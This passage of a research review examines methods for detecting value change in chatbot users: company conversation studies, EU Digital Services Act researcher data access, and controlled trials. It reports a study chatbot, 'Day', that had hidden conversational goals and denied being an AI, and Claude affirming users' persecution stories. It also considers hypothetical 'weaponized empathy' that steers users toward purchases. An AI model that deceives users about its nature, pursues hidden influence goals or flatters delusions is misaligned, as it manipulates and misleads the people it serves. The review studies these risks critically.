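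Categories also differ between companies. *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes how OpenAI and a Harvard economist studied 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations. They classed 28.3% of the messages as guidance, nearly five times Anthropic's 6% for personal guidance. ChatGPT's users may ask for more advice, but the two companies probably also define guidance differently.

### Scale and independence

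Unlike Moore and colleagues, who studied 19 histories, Sharma and colleagues started with a random sample of Claude.ai's consumer conversations, so they could estimate how often a pattern occurs across all of them. They could also find behaviour too rare to turn up in a few dozen interviews.

In return, outsiders have to accept the company's choice of questions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's first study of users' emotional well-being was prompted by its voice mode, which sounded so flirtatious in a 2024 demonstration that the company cut the sound. That was a sensible reason to study voice users, but it meant that the main sample excluded people who only typed. Even in a joint project, the company can keep control of the platform data. The MIT Media Lab, OpenAI's partner, says that OpenAI's team analysed the platform data while the Lab's team ran the trial.

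Companies also decide what to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from releasing data on how people use their products, even when the public would benefit. Readers cannot know how many analyses a company ran but did not publish. The published results are not necessarily too favourable, however. *Who's in Charge?* includes findings that embarrass Anthropic, such as Claude telling users "CONFIRMED" in response to stories of persecution. Two of its four authors work outside the company, and Sharma and colleagues presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

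In its summary, Anthropic says that "users are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for verdicts and scripts and usually accept them. The transcripts are much better evidence that users request and accept this advice than that they aren't being manipulated. A person can ask for advice and still receive a manipulative answer, and the study did not collect the evidence about users' decisions that could rule this out.

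Using Claude to rate Claude also risks systematic errors. If Opus 4.5 rates a confident verdict about someone's mother as acceptable because it would have written the same thing, it will miss the problem in every conversation where it occurs. Rating the same transcripts with another company's model would be a useful check, but would require sending users' private conversations to a competitor.

Outsiders can repeat parts of the method. Anthropic's and OpenAI's teams both published their instructions for classifying conversations, and researchers could apply either set to WildChat or to donated histories. They could also read the text of those conversations and ask donors what happened next. They cannot check the original results, because the conversations are not public. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for only a limited time, so its team had to use rated conversations to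 study trends. To check the zero result, an outside team would need access to new conversations, and the company currently decides whether to grant it.

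## Legal access to platform data

In the European Union, researchers may soon be able to study ChatGPT's data without OpenAI's permission. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a regulator can require a very large online platform or search engine to give data to independent researchers. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. It is still unclear whether the designation covers ordinary chats.

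### How researchers get non-public data

Article 40(4) covers data that the public cannot see. To request them, researchers must become "vetted", a status that applies only to one project. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a law firm's copy of the article, gives seven conditions:

1. The researcher belongs to a research organisation.
2. They are independent of commercial interests.
3. They disclose who funds the work.
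4. They can keep the data secure and confidential.
5. They need the data, and the request is proportionate to the purpose.
6. The research concerns "systemic risks" in the EU or a company's measures against them.
7. They will publish the results free of charge.

Every member of a team has to meet all seven conditions. *Article 40 DSA* (2025), guidance from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, says that a civil society group that does scientific research for a public-interest mission can count as a research organisation. It also says that disclosing a commercial interest is not enough to meet the second condition, so an academic whose project has OpenAI funding would probably fail it.

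Researchers apply through an online portal. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets the detailed rules and requires applicants to describe the data, the planned research, the risks to privacy and the safeguards. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides on the application. For ChatGPT, that regulator is Coimisiún na Meán. A researcher in Spain can apply through the Spanish regulator, but it only makes a first assessment. The deciding regulator has 80 working days to decide, or longer if it gives reasons.

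If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that sets the dates and the method of delivery. The company may have to transfer the data, or let the researchers analyse them in a secure computing environment without taking a copy. The company must also supply documentation such as codebooks and changelogs. Vetted researchers are not allowed to show the data to peer reviewers or reuse them for another project, so a second team that wanted to check a result would have to submit its own application.

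The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that providing them would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. The regulator then has 15 days to decide, and commercial concerns do not automatically justify a refusal. A company that disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense, though the regulator doesn't have to take part. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, adds that a company may need to appeal under Irish broadcasting law if it thinks the researcher is entitled to nothing.

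A disputed request could take more than seven months, even if everyone met their deadlines and nobody went to court. The deadlines for mediation are 5 working days to request it, 20 to appoint a mediator and 40 to reach an agreement. Added to the first 80, that makes 145 working days, or 29 weeks, plus 30 days for the objection and the decision on it.

### Public data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on a service. Researchers apply directly to the company and do not need to belong to a research organisation, but they must meet conditions 2 to 5 and study systemic risks in the EU. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells researchers to consider whether public data would be enough before applying for vetted status.

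Public data would rarely be enough for studying ChatGPT, because users' conversations are private. Article 40 could be more useful for studying Reddit, which the Commission designated as a very large platform on the same day. Researchers who study companion forums on Reddit could use Article 40(12) to request public posts. They could also use Article 40(4) to ask for records of posts that moderators removed, which studies of public posts miss.

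Companies do not always give researchers access to data, even when it is public. The European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On*. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* reports that X defined eligible researchers too narrowly and prohibited them from collecting public data independently, including by scraping (copying pages automatically).

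### The first requests

Vetted access began on 28 October 2025, and one team applied for TikTok data that day. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes how the Irish regulator turned the team down on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven conditions. Among other things, the team had not sufficiently explained its independence from commercial interests or proved that it could keep the data secure. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot project on how the procedure should work, so less experienced applicants may find it even harder to get approval.

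Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that by September the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, draw readers away from news sites. Researchers can therefore get vetted access to study a product built on generative AI, though a study of clicks is much less intrusive than one of private conversations.

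Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, point out that researchers often need data to win a grant, but without a grant they may lack the time and legal help to obtain the data. Some platforms told the team they would rather test researchers' hypotheses themselves. Pierri and colleagues object that companies can leave out important facts. They cite a joint study with Meta that left out Meta's temporary changes to its algorithms, which made its platforms look better at limiting misinformation than they usually are.

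According to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, researchers outside the EU can in principle become vetted too, as long as they study risks within the EU. To study risks in their own countries, they may have to rely on data that companies choose to share and can stop sharing. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later. The UK government expects Meta to bring new protections for American teenagers to Britain, and Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether those protections work.

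### ChatGPT as a search engine

The strictest DSA rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI declared 159.1 million such users for ChatGPT's search function. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that can respond to users in several ways, including by searching the web.

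The search engine label fits ChatGPT awkwardly because the DSA has no category for large AI services, according to a conference talk reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, the legal scholar Mast (2026) still considers the label defensible, since many people use ChatGPT to search and the law lets a search engine present its results in any format. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) argues that calling it a platform would have implied that its replies were other people's content, which could have protected OpenAI from liability.

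The Commission gives OpenAI four months to comply, "i.e. by January 2027". PPC Land gives almost the same date, the end of December, but MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, which would be only three months. On the Commission's timetable, a team that applied for ChatGPT data in early January could expect a decision around the end of April.

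### Does the designation cover ordinary chat?

If Ines asks ChatGPT for the salary of a nurse in Norway and it searches the web, the exchange clearly involves the search engine. If she asks whether she is selfish to leave her parents, ChatGPT may answer without searching. Stan cites Politico's reporting that the designation largely does not cover such conversations. According to MLex, a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and chat count as one service or two.

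Article 34(1) of the DSA (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) requires a designated company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine say there is a case that chat is a related system. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request data to study the risks described in Article 34(1), so they should be able to request chat data if chat counts as a related system. The Commission says it will gain powers to investigate "where applicable, any related system", but doesn't say whether chat is one.

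In a precedent against including chat, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging service, although both are in one app. ChatGPT's search and chat functions are more closely connected, since a user can move between them within one conversation. The argument for including chat is therefore fairly strong, but OpenAI could reply that the declared 159.1 million users were users of search. The Commission had not published its full decision when Mast commented in early September.

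Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that even if chat is excluded, the risk assessment should consider how OpenAI designs and trains the model, because this affects the information search users receive. Such an assessment might help researchers learn about the company's incentives, but it would not give them Ines's conversations.

### Services that remain outside

Article 40 applies only to services that the Commission has designated, and ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot on the list (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). Replika, Character.AI, Kindroid and Claude have not been designated, so a regulator could not use Article 40 to make Anthropic supply the conversations needed to check its finding of no distorted values. An AI feature inside a designated service can still be covered, as Google's AI Overviews are.

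Mast expects other chatbots with similar search functions to follow once they have enough users. A companion app that never searches the web would not qualify that way, however many users it had. Character.AI might partly qualify as a platform because users publish characters for one another, but that status would not necessarily cover private chats. *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2025) describes a "regulatory grey zone" for AI chatbots under both the DSA and Britain's Online Safety Act. Researchers therefore have the weakest rights to data from some of the apps people use specifically for companionship.

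### A sample request

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people who discuss their families with ChatGPT come to see family commitments as more optional. This would be a preference shift, which the DSA does not list as a risk. The closest of the DSA's risks, as listed in the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), is "serious negative consequences to personal physical and mental well-being". The researcher would have to argue that some users might withdraw from relatives and become isolated.

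"Respect for private and family life" is also on the list and seems more relevant, but someone who freely decides to skip Sunday lunch hasn't obviously lost that right. Freedom of thought would suit a study of manipulation better. It isn't on the list, but the phrase "in particular" before the listed rights suggests that others can count, so a researcher could argue that it does.

The main parts of an application might look like this:

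| Part | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | harm to mental well-being through growing isolation from family |
| Question | over 12 months, do users treat family commitments as more optional, and do ChatGPT's replies do so first? |
| Accounts | 10,000 adults in the EU, drawn at random from those active in the first month, including people who later stopped |
| Fields for each message | random codes for the account and conversation, time, sender, text, model version, whether ChatGPT searched the web |
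| Other records | changelogs, and results of experiments that changed how ChatGPT gives advice |
| Why the data are necessary | donated histories come from volunteers, and published company studies do not follow this change in individuals |
| Safeguards | secure environment; software removes names and contact details first; only totals for groups of 50 or more people leave |
| Left out | payment details, precise location, uploaded files |

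OpenAI would be most likely to object to providing the text. The researcher could ask for ready-made labels instead, but OpenAI might not have one for "treats a family commitment as optional". It would be better for the researcher to run their own labelling model inside the secure environment and have people check a small sample. The Commission's rules support this, because companies should not restrict researchers' software and the environment must have enough computing power.

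A company might also offer only monthly totals. Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the DSA nor the detailed rules define "data", and that platforms tend to take the word to mean aggregated, anonymised numbers. Totals would not show whether the user or ChatGPT first described visits to parents as a burden.

Because of the doubt about chat, the researcher could submit two applications, one for conversations that include a web search and one for the rest. The first could then succeed even if the regulator rejected the second. However, people probably search more often when they want facts than when they want to talk about their family, so the first set alone would be a poor sample of personal conversations.

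The application must also include a legal basis for using personal data, and chats about church or illness need extra justification because they reveal religion or health. The legal bases in the Commission's rules do not rely on users' consent, which avoids the selection bias of volunteer studies. But OpenAI could therefore hand over Ines's conversations without asking her, which is a good reason to keep the text in a secure environment.

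### What the data would not contain

Even complete records would begin with a user's first message. They could show that Ines asked about recipes in January, but not how much she cared about security or tradition then, unless she wrote about it. If she stopped mentioning her parents in June, the researcher could not tell whether she had lost interest in them or quarrelled with them. The records would also not include her sister's account or show whether Ines approved of how she had changed.

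Researchers could supplement platform data with a values questionnaire only for volunteers, who can already request their own histories under the GDPR, so Article 40 of the Digital Services Act would add little.

The company's experiments might provide the best evidence of causation. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares the results. The Commission's rules list these results among the data researchers can request. If one version of ChatGPT had offered more advice than the other, a researcher could compare how the two groups later wrote about their families. But OpenAI would have designed the test for its own purposes and may never have tested the kind of advice that interests the researcher.

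## Studies in which researchers control the chatbot

Companies run experiments to improve their products, so researchers studying values usually have to set up their own. Some build a chatbot, and others decide who will use an existing one and how. Either way, they know when each person will start, so they can record people's values beforehand instead of relying on participants' later recollections. They also know what instructions the model received. If they randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to none, they also have a comparison group.

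Suppose a researcher recruited 200 nurses like Ines in January, had them fill in a values questionnaire, and gave a chatbot to a random half. In both halves, some nurses would go through a break-up or see a friend emigrate. If the half with the chatbot had moved further from security and tradition by December, the chatbot would be the most likely explanation. The researcher still wouldn't know whether it had changed Ines in particular, because she might have moved just as far without it.

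### A companion with hidden goals

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) describe a month-long study of "Day", a companion chatbot they built. They recruited 22 adults, mostly in their twenties, through personal contacts. The consent form explained that Day was an AI that imitates human behaviour, but they instructed Day to present itself as a person. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI. On average, participants chatted with Day for 3.4 hours over about nine sessions and 26 days.

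Before each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the person's whole chat history and wrote a psychological profile, a list of memories, advice on how to talk to the person and goals for the conversation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then used these notes to chat as Day, the chatbot. The researchers also gave Day one of two styles. In the "vertical" style it kept asking about the same subject, and in the "horizontal" style it acted bored and moved on.

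The interviewer revealed this in stages during a 40-minute interview. Participants first went through their own chats and picked out interesting moments, then read extracts from other people's chats. After that, the interviewer showed them Day's profile of them, its memories and its goals. Day's goals for one woman were to explore how her empathy affected her choices and ambitions, and why she had a daily ritual of drinking coffee she disliked.

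Half the participants said that Day had sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mainly because it asked so many questions. After seeing the goals, all 22 reinterpreted their conversations. One called Day "the mastermind of our conversation". Another was glad that the goals had kept Day from being dull, but feared that knowing about them would leave him constantly looking for hooks. A third participant didn't care, saying that nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one. Twelve wanted to set limits themselves, for example by telling Day not to dig so deeply when they were tired.

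These reactions are closer to endorsement than most reactions interviewers collect, because participants had seen Day's strategy for influencing the conversation. But the study examined who controlled the conversation and did not test whether Day had changed what mattered to participants.

The reveal also exposed mistakes that participants could hardly have found on their own. One participant thought Day had learned that they didn't want to go deeper into a subject, but the horizontal style never went deeper with anyone. Three laughed at themselves for changing their behaviour to try to influence Day. Sixteen of the 22 still believed that Day adapted to them. They were partly right, because Gemini updated its profile of them before every session.

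The researchers did not assign Day's styles at random. Day was vertical until 22 July, horizontal until 22 August and then vertical again, and 18 participants experienced both styles. Someone who found Day less pushy in August might have been reacting to the new style or might have got used to Day.

One participant's file contained an instruction for Day to "gently challenge" the person's "transactional" view of kindness, meaning their feeling that every favour creates a debt. The researchers therefore had a record of a plan to change the participant's values about giving and receiving, which a user's own chat history would not contain. If they had asked the participant about favours before and after the month, they could have tested whether the plan worked.

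Participants can still change their behavior because they know they are being studied, even when researchers control the chatbot. One participant felt she had to tell the chatbot, Day, more about herself than she would normally tell an AI, because she knew the research was about values. Another deliberately gave certain answers so that Day would capture his values.

### Being understood and being changed

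Yun and colleagues used the same conversations for *AI and My Values*, in which 20 people judged how well AI could read their values. Nineteen of them also took part in the other Day study, so the two samples largely overlap. Participants filled in the 57-item PVQ-RR once, and a model then predicted each person's answers from their chats with Day.

The model matched people's answers exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two random answers on a six-point scale would be within one point of each other 44% of the time, so the model did better than chance but was far from precise. When participants compared the two sets of results without labels, 15 of the 20 thought their own answers better reflected their values.

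Models also wrote answers in each person's voice to questions about wealth and community, and to questions the person would ask a potential friend. Participants rated the answers from "not like me at all" (0%) to "very much like me" (100%). Answers based on a month of chats averaged 77%, just slightly above the 73% average for answers based only on the 19 scores from a single questionnaire.

By the end, 13 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, and seven thought it can have them. The 13 include anyone who already believed this, and the study had no comparison group. Participants had also just spent a long session looking at detailed portraits of themselves, with fluent explanations that could persuade even when wrong. One man had rated the importance of his country's security 5 out of 6. The model gave it 2 because he had never talked about it. When he read this,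 he said, "Wait, this one is really true." The model had treated the lack of any mention as evidence that he didn't care about security, and its explanation made him doubt his own answer.

Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot's replies sound caring but serve to steer people or extract information from them. The idea draws on worst-case scenarios that came up in the interviews, and the study did not observe it. Yun and colleagues argue that people can often work out what another person wants from them, such as money or affection, and sense when something is off. A chatbot's aims come from its training and instructions, which users can't see. This contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because people do fall for confidence tricksters, but a company could use the same approach on millions of users rather than one victim at a time.

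A chatbot can exploit people's values without changing them. For example, it could use the information that a user wants to be a good daughter by telling her that good daughters remember birthdays, then suggesting a paid plan with reminders. Her values would be the same afterwards, so questionnaires given before and after would show no change, even if the chatbot had manipulated her. A chatbot with almost no information about someone can also affect which of their values are most prominent in their thinking.

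### A ten-minute conversation about someone else's dilemma

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether a short conversation could shape users' values. Their 200 US participants each completed three rounds in one session. In each round, they read a real request for advice from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and answered a different third of the PVQ-RR values questionnaire, with one item for each of the 19 values. One Reddit poster, for example, had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live.

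In the second round, the researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss the request with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, or to read a fixed AI-written text about it. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything, and did not mention any values in the instructions. Nobody used AI in the first or third round.

The main measure was a personal-focus score. It takes the average for openness to change and self-enhancement (power and achievement) and subtracts the average for conservation and self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). A score of zero means that personal and social concerns matter equally. The effect of talking to a model is then:

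(change in the chat group) − (change in the reading group)

The shift was 0.43 points for ChatGPT (0.51 standard deviations), 0.38 for Claude (0.46) and 0.31 for Gemini (0.37). Experiments that deliberately try to change people's values produce effects of similar size, which Rahman and colleagues describe as small to medium. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which rose 0.54 to 0.59 points more than in the reading group. Self-transcendence fell in the centred scores but barely changed in the raw ratings, so people gave power and achievement more weight without reporting that they cared much less about others.

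By the third round, a few minutes later, the difference between the chat groups and the reading group had almost disappeared (−0.06 to +0.08 points). Since the second round, the chat groups' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points and the reading group's had risen by 0.11, so the reading group's rise accounted for about a third of the narrowing. All four groups still ended the session with a higher personal-focus score than they had at the start. Thinking about three such dilemmas in a row may have been enough to raise the scores.

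The reading group also saw about 350 words of AI-written text under the same "AI assistant" label, so the experiment measures what conversation adds to reading AI text. Measuring the effect of AI as a whole would require a group that saw no AI in any round. The fixed text only repeated points from the request, while the live models could raise others, and people who chatted took a median of 3.7 minutes longer over the round. New arguments or extra time to think could therefore explain part of the shift.

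Participants' opinions of the models did not significantly predict how far their priorities moved, so asking who liked the chatbot would not have identified the people who shifted most. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues that comes closer to testing manipulation. Five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgments changed those judgments for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which supports the worry that interviews miss influence people do not notice.

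A shift that lasts only minutes could still matter if someone makes a decision during it. Ines could sign the contract to work abroad straight after such a conversation and still be bound by it long after her priorities had returned to normal. The experiment does not rule this out, because Rahman and colleagues did not score which option people's advice favoured, and the dilemmas belonged to strangers. When discussing their own lives, people might be harder to sway, or they might talk for longer and reveal more, giving the model more influence.

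### A month of ChatGPT

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much longer randomised trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the same trial in 2025. The new paper adds results about whom people would choose to talk to, but it doesn't independently confirm the earlier findings because the participants are the same.

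The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. They also assigned each person to use text or one of two voices. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with a chatbot, a human or both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
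|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can compare topics but not users with non-users. After adjusting for starting preferences, the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group as in the non-personal group. Only the personal group's decline in choosing a human differed significantly from the non-personal group's. These results suggest that familiarity with the product was not enough to change people's preferences.

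The groups' starting preferences are a reason for caution. Random assignment should make groups similar, yet 31.6% of the personal group already chose AI at the start, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. With about 330 people in each group, chance would rarely produce such a large gap, but uneven drop-out could. The analysis includes only 39% of the 2,539 people enrolled, because many left or did not complete enough tasks. People who disliked telling a chatbot about their feelings may have been especially likely to leave the personal group. Adjusting for starting preferences helps, but the people who stayed may have differed in other ways.

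Shi and colleagues also looked for behaviour in the conversations that predicted people's later choices. Participants whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to choose AI afterwards, and their odds of doing so were nearly twice as high for each standard deviation increase in validation. But the researchers randomised only the topics, so participants who were already starting to like ChatGPT might have told it about more problems and received more validation as a result.

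The averages conceal a lot of movement in both directions. Overall, the share choosing AI rose by 6.5 percentage points, from 25.4% to 31.9%. To estimate how many people changed their answer, give each person a score of +1 if they began choosing AI, −1 if they stopped and 0 if they did neither. The variance of these scores is the share of people who changed minus the square of the average change. The paper's test result (t = 3.88 for 981 people) implies a standard deviation of about 0.525, so:

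share who changed ≈ 0.525² + 0.065² ≈ 0.28

For the difference between the two groups to be 6.5 points, about 17% of participants must have begun choosing AI and about 11% must have stopped. Some of them may have answered inconsistently. But if most of the changes were real, roughly one participant in nine moved away from AI in a month when the average moved towards it. Interviews with people from both groups could help explain why they changed in opposite directions.

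All of this concerns a preference that people stated in a survey, not a value. The trial did not record whom they actually turned to, and it had no follow-up survey after their daily sessions stopped.

### Choosing a chatbot and being given one

Participants in a trial use a chatbot because a researcher asked them to, whereas Ines chose to start and kept going. Shorter experiments in the same paper suggest that this difference affects how people respond to AI. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. AI got better ratings than human partners only from people who had preferred AI. A model scored the AI's replies to these people as no more empathetic than its replies to others. A trial that assigns everyone to the same chatbot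 mixes willing and reluctant users, so its average result may not show how a chatbot affects people who seek out a companion.

Afterwards, 70.1% of the people who had talked with an AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that interacting with AI makes people more willing to choose it again. However, the numbers of people in each group point to a somewhat different explanation:

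| Five-minute partner | Preferred AI before | Preferred AI for next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68% | 70.1% |
| Another participant | 62% | 45.5% |

Most of the difference comes from people who became less keen on AI after talking with a person. The first question offered "another participant" and the second "a human stranger", but that change seems unlikely to have made humans more attractive. People also found their human partners much less judgmental than they had expected. A sympathetic stranger may have surprised them more than the chatbot did. If so, encouraging chatbot users to talk to other people might shift their preferences more than changing the chatbot would.

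### Comparing a companion with word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or, as a comparison, to play text-based word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Everyone completed four surveys and gave interviews on the first and last days. Both groups had a daily routine and the same contact with researchers, so these factors could not easily explain a difference between the groups.

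The trial found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. A large average effect over three weeks is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a small one. A simple comparison of two groups of about 90 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The shift in the advice experiment was about that size immediately after the conversation, when it was strongest.

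Some participants did report effects. Those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. They also tended to have a stronger desire for social connection, though they were not lonelier. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that this desire leads people to see the chatbot as humanlike, which in turn increases its impact. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign how humanlike the chatbot seemed. People who readily see a mind in a chatbot may also more readily believe that it has changed them. Researchers could test the explanation by randomly assigning people to more or less humanlike versions of the same chatbot.

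### Short trials and lasting values

Even the longer trials involve little conversation compared with heavy everyday use. A minimum of five minutes a day for 28 days adds up to 2 hours and 20 minutes, and ten minutes a day for 21 days adds up to three and a half hours, though many participants probably did more. Someone who talks with a chatbot for half an hour on five evenings a week spends 130 hours on it in a year. A trial that finds no effect after a few hours can't rule out an effect after a hundred. Researchers also can't estimate the long-term effect by multiplying a short-term one, because people may get used to a chatbot's influence or tire of it, and a shift that fades within minutes may never build up.

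Of these studies, only the advice experiment reports people's values both before and after they used a chatbot, and it lasted about half an hour. Its scores may reflect what was on people's minds at the time. Someone who has just considered a stranger's career might rate success as more important for a while without caring more about it in general. A change in values should also show up when that person is thinking about other things, such as money or church, and after some time away from the chatbot.

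Scores can also change because people start to read the questions differently. Some participants in the second Day study realised only when they saw the model's answers that they had misunderstood PVQ-RR items. One woman said that, as a Korean, she always picked something in the middle, and that she might answer more like the AI if she took the questionnaire again. Her score could then change considerably while her values stayed the same. A comparison group helps if both groups misread the questions equally often, but a chatbot that discusses values with its users might change how only they read the questions.

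Researchers could lengthen these trials and add a follow-up, but they can't ethically assign every kind of use. Day's hidden goals were mild, and the researchers revealed them within weeks. No ethics board should let researchers give someone a companion that threatens suicide when its user wants to leave, or one that encourages a delusion for months. To study the most serious harms, researchers have to study people who have already had such conversations.

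## Combining methods to detect a change in values

Interviews with AI users rely on memory, and chat histories leave out most of a user's life. Researchers can compensate through triangulation, which means checking a conclusion with methods that have different weaknesses. If a user's diary, her chats and her sister all point to June as the month her priorities changed, they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Often, though, the sources conflict, and researchers have to work out why.

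### What people report and what their chats show

Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*, compared how 22 qualitative researchers described AI with how they behaved towards it. Before one of three workshops, participants answered survey questions about their expectations and worries. In a 45-minute session, they then used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Perplexity to summarise invented interview transcripts, and looked at one another's chats. Afterwards they picked images to represent AI and discussed their choices.

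One participant called AI "the car that I am driving", but told Claude "Excellent work!" Gulay and colleagues use the term "relational dissonance" for this gap between how people describe their relationship with an AI and how they act in the conversation. Fourteen of the 22 participants mostly gave the chatbot orders or coached it, but some shifted within minutes to treating it as a partner or teacher. A researcher who had only the survey and the discussion might have concluded that these people used AI purely as a tool.

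The chats don't prove that conclusion wrong, because people also thank cash machines and swear at printers. The concept of dissonance may also be too easy to apply. Another participant compared AI to a calculator and gave it firm instructions, and the team counted this as dissonance too, on the grounds that a calculator doesn't need firm instructions. If both praise and orders count, most conversations would qualify. Gulay and colleagues do not treat either the description or the behaviour as the correct one. They also acknowledge that telling participants to work "in partnership with your AI" may have encouraged the behaviour they observed.

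*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared 24 sets of survey answers with 24 exported ChatGPT histories. Of the 93 people who started the survey, 80 finished it, 51 opened the page for donating their ChatGPT history and 24 uploaded it.

| Measure | Survey group compared with log group |
|---|---|
| Sessions per week | about 2.5 more |
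| Sessions on a typical day, and their length | about the same |
| Typical prompt is a short paragraph | 13 more people out of 24 |
| Typical prompt is one short sentence | 10 fewer people |
| Uses ChatGPT for coding | 9 fewer people |
| Uses ChatGPT for languages or translation | 10 fewer people |
| Kinds of task (median) | 2, compared with 4 |

The survey was therefore a reasonable guide to how much people used ChatGPT, but a poor guide to how they used it. To protect privacy, Voncken did not link anyone's answers to their ChatGPT history, so some of the differences between the survey and the logs may be differences between the people in each group. The labelling software could also assign several kinds of task to one prompt, which may have made the log group's use look more varied.

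*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam et al., 2026) avoided the first problem by comparing self-reports with chat histories from the same 52 people, who donated about 140,000 prompts. The team looked for "oracle" use, which means asking a chatbot for a judgment or decision on a personal question with no agreed answer, such as whether to leave a partner. Participants underestimated how often they did this. Many were surprised and dissatisfied when they saw the analysis, and planned to use chatbots less in this way. A survey alone would have missed both the extent of the habit and people's disapproval of it.

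### Reddit histories and interviews

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined a much larger set of records with interviews. The team identified Replika users by searching the main Replika forum for phrases such as "my Replika", then collected each user's Reddit posts from the year before and the year after their first appearance in a Replika forum. The comparison groups were people who posted about other AI chatbots, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who posted in forums about films or cute animals. After matching people on their earlier activity, wording and signs of distress, the team compared 1,984 Replika users with several thousand people in each group.

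Software then estimated how many posts showed signs of loneliness or suicidal thoughts. Both increased more among Replika users than in any comparison group. For loneliness, the relative differences ranged from 63% to 106%. The study also subtracted each comparison group's change from the Replika users' change, which gave differences of 0.44 to 0.58. These seem to be percentage points, which would mean about four to six extra posts showing loneliness per thousand.

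The team also interviewed 18 users of companion apps for an hour each. One no longer saw the need for friends because "Replika is enough for me". Another used a character resembling a friend to rehearse what he wanted to say to her. The average increase in posts expressing loneliness could therefore hide opposite changes in individual users.

The interviews suggest another explanation for the increase. One man had lost his partner and chose a celebrity character who resembled her. Grief like his could lead someone both to write lonelier posts and to seek an AI companion. Matching on earlier posts would not account for a recent bereavement never mentioned on Reddit. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such events.

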